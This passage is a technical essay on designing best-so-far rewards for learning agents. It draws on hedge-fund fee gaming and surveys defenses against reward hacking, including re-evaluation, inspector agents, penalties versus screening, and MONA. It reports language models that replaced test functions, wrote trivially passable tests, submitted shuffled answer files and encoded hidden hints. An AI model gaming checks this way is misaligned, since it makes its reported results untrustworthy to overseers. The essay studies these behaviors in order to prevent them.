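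Resets without a penalty undo most of these corrections. According to the investment association CAIA, Ben-David, Birru and Rossi found that hedge fund investors effectively paid about 50% of their profits in performance fees, although their contracts specified about 20%. This was partly because investors can't set losses in one fund against gains in another. In 2008, they lost $147.1 billion before fees and still paid $4.4 billion in performance fees. It was also because managers and investors often give up on a fund after losses, so later gains never make up for them. In Lan and colleagues' model, an option to restart makes performance fees a larger part of a manager's expected pay.

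A learning agent has the same opportunity if it can reset the task within one episode and start with a new mark. The designer can keep the old mark after a reset or penalize the shortfall each time. In the example, if every loss returns the agent to the mark, a penalty of more than one-seventh of each loss stops it from gambling on any step. Penalizing only the final shortfall would not work, because the reset would already have erased it. If the designer keeps the old mark, however, the agent may go a long time without reward after an accidental failure.

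### Changing the mark

A designer can set a fixed mark that doesn't depend on the agent's results, such as the best published result or the score of a standard method. This prevents the agent from lowering the mark with a poor first attempt and false records from raising it.

An outside mark removes the last-step gamble if losses below it count as much as gains above it, but not if only gains count. In *Carrot and Stick*, Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero (2021) model fund managers with private information and find that investors can steer a fund towards the risk they want by tying fees symmetrically to a suitable benchmark. A designer can do the same by setting the reward at each step to s − B, where B is the outside mark. This rewards a high average over the episode, so it is the wrong choice for a search where only the best result matters.

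*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a compromise between a fixed mark and a moving one. It trains a language model to write machine-learning programs and converts each program's score to a reward between 0 and 1. The top of the score range is the best score so far, and the bottom is the 16th-best score minus a quarter of the gap between those two scores.

Suppose the 16 best scores are 100, 102 and so on up to 130, and the reward scale is linear over a range from 92.5 to 130. A score of 130 then gets a reward of 1.00, and a score of 120 gets 0.73. After a false score of 500, the same two scores get 0.26 and 0.24. Legitimate programs still get some reward, unlike under a running maximum, but the difference in reward between a good program and a better one almost disappears. *Frontis-MA1* then adjusts the weights within each group of attempts, which restores much of the difference. It also limits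 the range for tasks with a known maximum.

Lowering the mark after losses helps an agent that has fallen too far behind to earn anything, but it also rewards the agent for losing ground and recovering it. Suppose the mark drops by half the shortfall after each loss, and the agent starts at 100 and scores 120, 90, 115 and 130. It earns 20 for reaching 120. The score of 90 then lowers the mark from 120 to 105, so the agent earns 10 for reaching 115 and 15 for reaching 130. Its total reward is 45 for a net gain of 30. An agent that alternated between 130 and 100 would earn 15 each time it returned to 130.

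Lowering the mark also encourages gambling, because it makes a loss easier to recover from. In the example, when the agent is at the mark with two steps left, the safe action is worth 2.5 and the risky action is worth 1.95 under a fixed mark. If the mark drops by half the shortfall, the risky action is worth 2.48. If it drops by 60% of the shortfall, the risky action is worth 2.58, and the agent gambles.

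The designer can prevent both effects by making the reward equal to the change in the mark, so that the agent receives a negative reward when the mark falls. In the example, the agent receives 20, −15, 10 and 15, for a total of 30 again. The designer can also lower the mark only for reasons outside the agent's control, such as the discovery that an earlier record was false.

### Changing what counts as a record

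None of these changes stops a scoring program from making mistakes. For that, the designer has to check a record before paying for it.

When a score beats the mark, the program can evaluate the solution again several times, discard the original score, and use the average of the new ones for both the reward and the mark. If an agent submits the same solution 100 times without this check, noise inflates its best score by about 2.51 standard deviations of the noise on average. With 16 new evaluations per apparent record, the average inflation is at most about 0.63 standard deviations. The check requires 16 more evaluations for each apparent record, and some small but real improvements will fail it.

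Fresh evaluations don't catch an exploit that works every time. Hidden tests can, but each pass or fail reveals a little about them. After thousands of submissions, the search may have found solutions that suit those particular tests, so the designer should keep another set for the final evaluation.

An independent inspector can check how a solution earned its score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which coding agents repeatedly improve a program. After a program is scored, a second agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper doesn't build on programs that the second agent rejects.

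The test problem was to fit 26 circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each version twice with the same budget of 40 million tokens. The table covers the versions in which agents couldn't consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Inspection | Programs per run | Share rejected | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
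| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that inspection helped the stronger model, but that model's best valid score was the same with and without inspection. With the database, the score was slightly lower with inspection (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). The weaker model produced no exploits, so inspection only used up part of its budget.

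Inspection did keep false scores out of the record. Without it, the stronger model's highest recorded score was above 10 billion, and Ishibashi and colleagues had to exclude all scores above 3 afterwards. A simple calculation would have caught those scores during the search. The 26 circles can't cover more than the area of the unit square, so their radii can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. A designer should set limits like this before adding an inspector, which can then look for exploits with believable scores.

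*Frontis-MA1* uses a language model to inspect each program before it runs. Some models, particularly small ones in early experiments, had stopped improving on hard tasks and were submitting shuffled copies of the sample answer file. If the inspecting model detects an exploit, the program doesn't run and receives a reward of −0.5. This saves computing time, but the inspection can't take into account what the program would have done, and the paper doesn't report how well the check worked.

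### Penalties and screening

After an inspector finds an exploit, the designer can penalize the attempt or leave it out of training, which is called screening. *Steering RL Training*, a LessWrong forum post, compares the two. In its experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, learned to solve programming problems while able to replace the function that tested its answers. After training without any correction, it exploited this flaw in 79% of its answers.

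With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced the rate to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems than a model trained without the flaw. Screening was slightly less effective because it removed only wrong answers that passed by using the exploit. The model could still earn reward for correct answers that also replaced the test function, so it still did this occasionally.

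Penalties also worked better with imperfect monitors. Across all monitors, exploitation rose above 20% in four training runs with screening and one with penalties. But penalties hurt the models' programming more. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening scored 2.3 percentage points higher, probably because a mistaken penalty discourages good code while mistaken screening only wastes it.

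The run that failed with penalties shows how to set their size. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5, and an undetected exploit earned 3.5. The monitor caught 90% of exploits and subtracted 3 from each, so an exploit earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, still more than an honest wrong answer. If the monitor catches a share d of exploits and wrongly penalizes a share f of honest answers, the penalty has to exceed

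extra reward from an undetected exploit / (d − f).

Here the extra reward is 3. If the monitor catches 90% of exploits (d = 0.9) and raises no false alarms, the penalty has to be above 3.33. If it also flags 10% of honest answers (f = 0.1), the penalty has to be above 3.75. A monitor that flags honest answers as often as exploits does not deter exploits at any penalty.

Under a best-so-far reward, one exploit can earn far more than this. The false score of 500 in the earlier example earned 380. If the monitor catches 90% of such exploits and the designer withholds the reward from those, an exploit still earns 38 on average. The penalty for a caught exploit then has to be above 42, even without false alarms. Capping the reward for records that haven't passed a full check allows a smaller penalty, which does less damage when the monitor is wrong.

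The credit formula can also limit the effect of a penalty. In *Frontis-MA1*'s version of the entropic objective, no attempt's credit can fall below −1, so beyond some point a larger penalty has almost no further effect.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method in which the agent screens its own experience, without a separate inspector. When an action brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then uses what the agent had already learned to estimate how well each copy would do. If the estimate is lower for the copy trained with the new experience, the agent discards that experience.

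In seven simulated tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the correct reward. In one task, a robot arm could earn a false bonus of 50 by staying in a small area. The method needs some exploit-free data to start with and takes extra computing time. In a task where the exploit distorted what the agent saw, the method worked only with a separate model of the true situation.

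### Exploits that take several steps

Some exploits begin with an action that looks harmless. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that first writes tests for a program and then the program itself. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thorough they were. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests.

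MONA trains the model only on each step's immediate reward, so the model gets no credit for making a later step easier. To keep the model working towards the final goal, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later. In the programming task, MONA produced a lower measured reward than ordinary training, but its programs did better on the separate tests.

The overseer has to judge an action without seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues show why in a second task, where a model rewrites a loan application as a summary that omits the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from that summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at the nationality through the summary's tone. MONA prevented this, but the hints returned when approval depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step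 exploits, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, which they thought designers could still monitor and correct.

MONA is suited to preventing sandbagging in which a model gives a poor first answer to earn more for the second. But with a best-so-far reward, it treats every step as the final one. A loss no longer reduces the reward the agent is trying to maximize, so the agent in the example would gamble whenever it was at the mark. The overseer would have to rate the safe action more than 0.5 above the risky one to prevent this. MONA also removes the reward for detours that the overseer doesn't understand, and allowing detours is one of the main reasons to use a best-so-far reward.

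### Rare losses behind a good record

Some gambles win nearly every time but lose a great deal when they fail. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes an imaginary manager, Oz, who has no investment skill and a $100 million fund. Each year Oz sells about 111 contracts for $100,000 each, and each contract pays the buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% probability occurs. Oz puts all the money in government bonds that yield 4%.

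In nine years out of ten, Oz keeps the buyers' money and the fund gains about 15.5%. In the tenth, the fund loses almost everything. The chance of five good years in a row is 59%, and Oz's expected fees over that time are more than $19 million.

Foster and Young prove that a manager without skill can copy any series of above-market returns by making fair bets. To beat a benchmark by a factor x in one year, the manager makes a bet that multiplies the fund by x with probability 1/x and loses everything otherwise. The chance of beating the benchmark by 10% five years in a row is therefore 1/1.1⁵, or about 62%. If the contract has no penalties, the manager can expect to earn at least as large a share of the fund's expected value in fees as a manager who achieves the same returns through skill.

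Delaying the manager's pay doesn't solve this. If investors held all of Oz's fees for five years and cancelled them after a crash, Oz would still have a 59% chance of collecting them. A clawback takes back fees already paid, so it can't recover more than those fees, even if the fund lost much more. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), also by Foster and Young, concludes that deferred pay and clawbacks will fail unless investors can see the manager's positions and strategy. No pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Foster and Young find that the problem remains substantial even with direct penalties for poor performance.

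A personal stake doesn't solve the problem either, as Young and Foster (2008) note in a later version of *The Hedge Fund Game*. Oz's bet is fair, so a risk-neutral manager loses nothing on average by having money in the fund. The stake works in the earlier example only because the risky action lowers the average score.

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling*, are more optimistic about a related problem. The managers they model have real skill but may take hidden risks to look better for a while. Makarov and Plantin propose long-term contracts that discourage this by adjusting the payment dates as the manager's results come in.

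Foster and Young's argument is much weaker for a designer who can run the same policy hundreds of times independently than for an investor, who sees only one history of the fund. To gain 10% in a year, Oz's kind of bet must have about a 9% chance of failing, so 32 one-year runs have a 95% chance of at least one crash. A gain of 1% allows a failure probability of about 1%, and it then takes about 300 runs to have the same chance of seeing a crash. The agent can't make the crash much rarer without making the gain smaller, because a fund can't lose more than everything it has.

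A score with no lower limit doesn't have this protection, since an agent could earn the same steady gain by accepting a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous loss. Reruns also fail if the simulator leaves out the event that causes the crash, or if the policy behaves differently in tests. In these cases, the designer, like Foster and Young's investors, needs to see what the agent is doing as well as its results.

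Deferring the reward is also easier with an agent. The designer can store an attempt and train on it only after finishing the checks. The delay doesn't discount the reward if the software still credits it to the original action. A clawback is less reliable because training on the false reward has already changed the policy.

### A test plan

To check a correction, the designer should first map when the agent takes risks. With training paused and random exploration switched off, the designer places the agent at different shortfalls with different numbers of steps left and records how often it chooses the risky action. If the actions have no clear order of risk, the designer can measure each action's risk by the spread of scores that follow it.

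The next table lists further comparisons. Each one needs newly trained agents, since an agent trained on ten-step episodes may do badly in longer ones simply because they are unfamiliar.

| What to vary | What to compare | Likely sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 10 and 20 steps, with the step count visible or hidden | Gambling moves with the deadline or disappears when the count is hidden |
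| Reset rule | Free, delayed and charged resets | Gambling increases as resets become cheaper |
| Reward | Best-so-far and ordinary score-change rewards | Only agents with the best-so-far reward gamble |
| Scoring | Visible scores and hidden tests | The correction improves only the visible score |

If agents gamble equally often under both rewards, the cause is probably the training method or the task. For example, agents that have never found the safe action can't choose it.

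Each version needs several training runs. In *Steering RL Training*, most runs either avoided the exploit completely or ended with exploit rates of 40–60%. If a correction fails in a third of runs, the chance of seeing no failures is 30% with three runs and 4% with eight.

The results should include the best, mean and worst scores for the same number of attempts, plus the final score if people will use it. The worst single score tends to fall as the number of attempts grows, so the average of the lowest tenth is easier to compare. These figures show whether a correction removed a harmful gamble or just made the agent do less.

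### From diagnosis to a corrected reward

Suppose an agent makes ten changes to a pumping station's settings each night, and the station runs on the final settings all the next day. The score is the percentage of energy saved compared with the original settings. A cautious change adds 1 point, while a bold one adds 5 with probability 0.3 and subtracts 5 otherwise. The agent has learned the best strategy for a plain best-so-far reward.

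The agent's best setting each night saves 10.5% on average, but the setting used the next day saves only 7%. On 70% of days, the saving is 4%. The map shows cautious changes on the first nine steps and a bold one on the tenth. Agents trained with 20 changes make the bold change on the twentieth, and agents trained on ordinary score changes never make a bold change. So the bold final change is caused by the reward combined with a known deadline.

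Returning to the night's best setting each morning would be the simplest solution, and the plain reward would then be correct. But suppose the station can't do this, because the pumps respond differently after each change.

The designer tries a penalty of 20% of the final shortfall. The agent now makes a cautious tenth and last change when it is at the mark. But a disturbance sometimes lowers the saving by a point just before that change, and the map shows that the agent then still makes a bold one. The bold change has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0 for a cautious one.

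A charge of 30% would make the bold change worse by only 0.06, which is probably too little for the agent to learn from noisy results. The designer chooses 40%, which makes it worse by 0.48, and spreads the charge over the night:

reward = 0.6 × max(0, s − h) + 0.4 × (s − previous score).

The next table gives the expected results on nights without a disturbance.

| Reward | Average best saving | Average final saving | Worst final saving |
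|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best-so-far | 10.5% | 7% | 4% |
| With the 40% charge | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The designer then tests an emergency restart, which returns the station to its original settings. The restart must leave the high-water mark unchanged, and the agent must not earn reward for any rise in the score that the restart causes. Otherwise the agent could make a risky change, restart if the score fell, and earn back the reward it lost.

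The last test checks that the agent will still take a worthwhile risk. The designer gives it a bold change that succeeds with probability 0.7 and raises the saving by 2 points on average. When the agent is at the mark with one step left, the bold change earns an average of 2.9 under the new reward and a cautious change earns 1, so the agent should choose the bold one.
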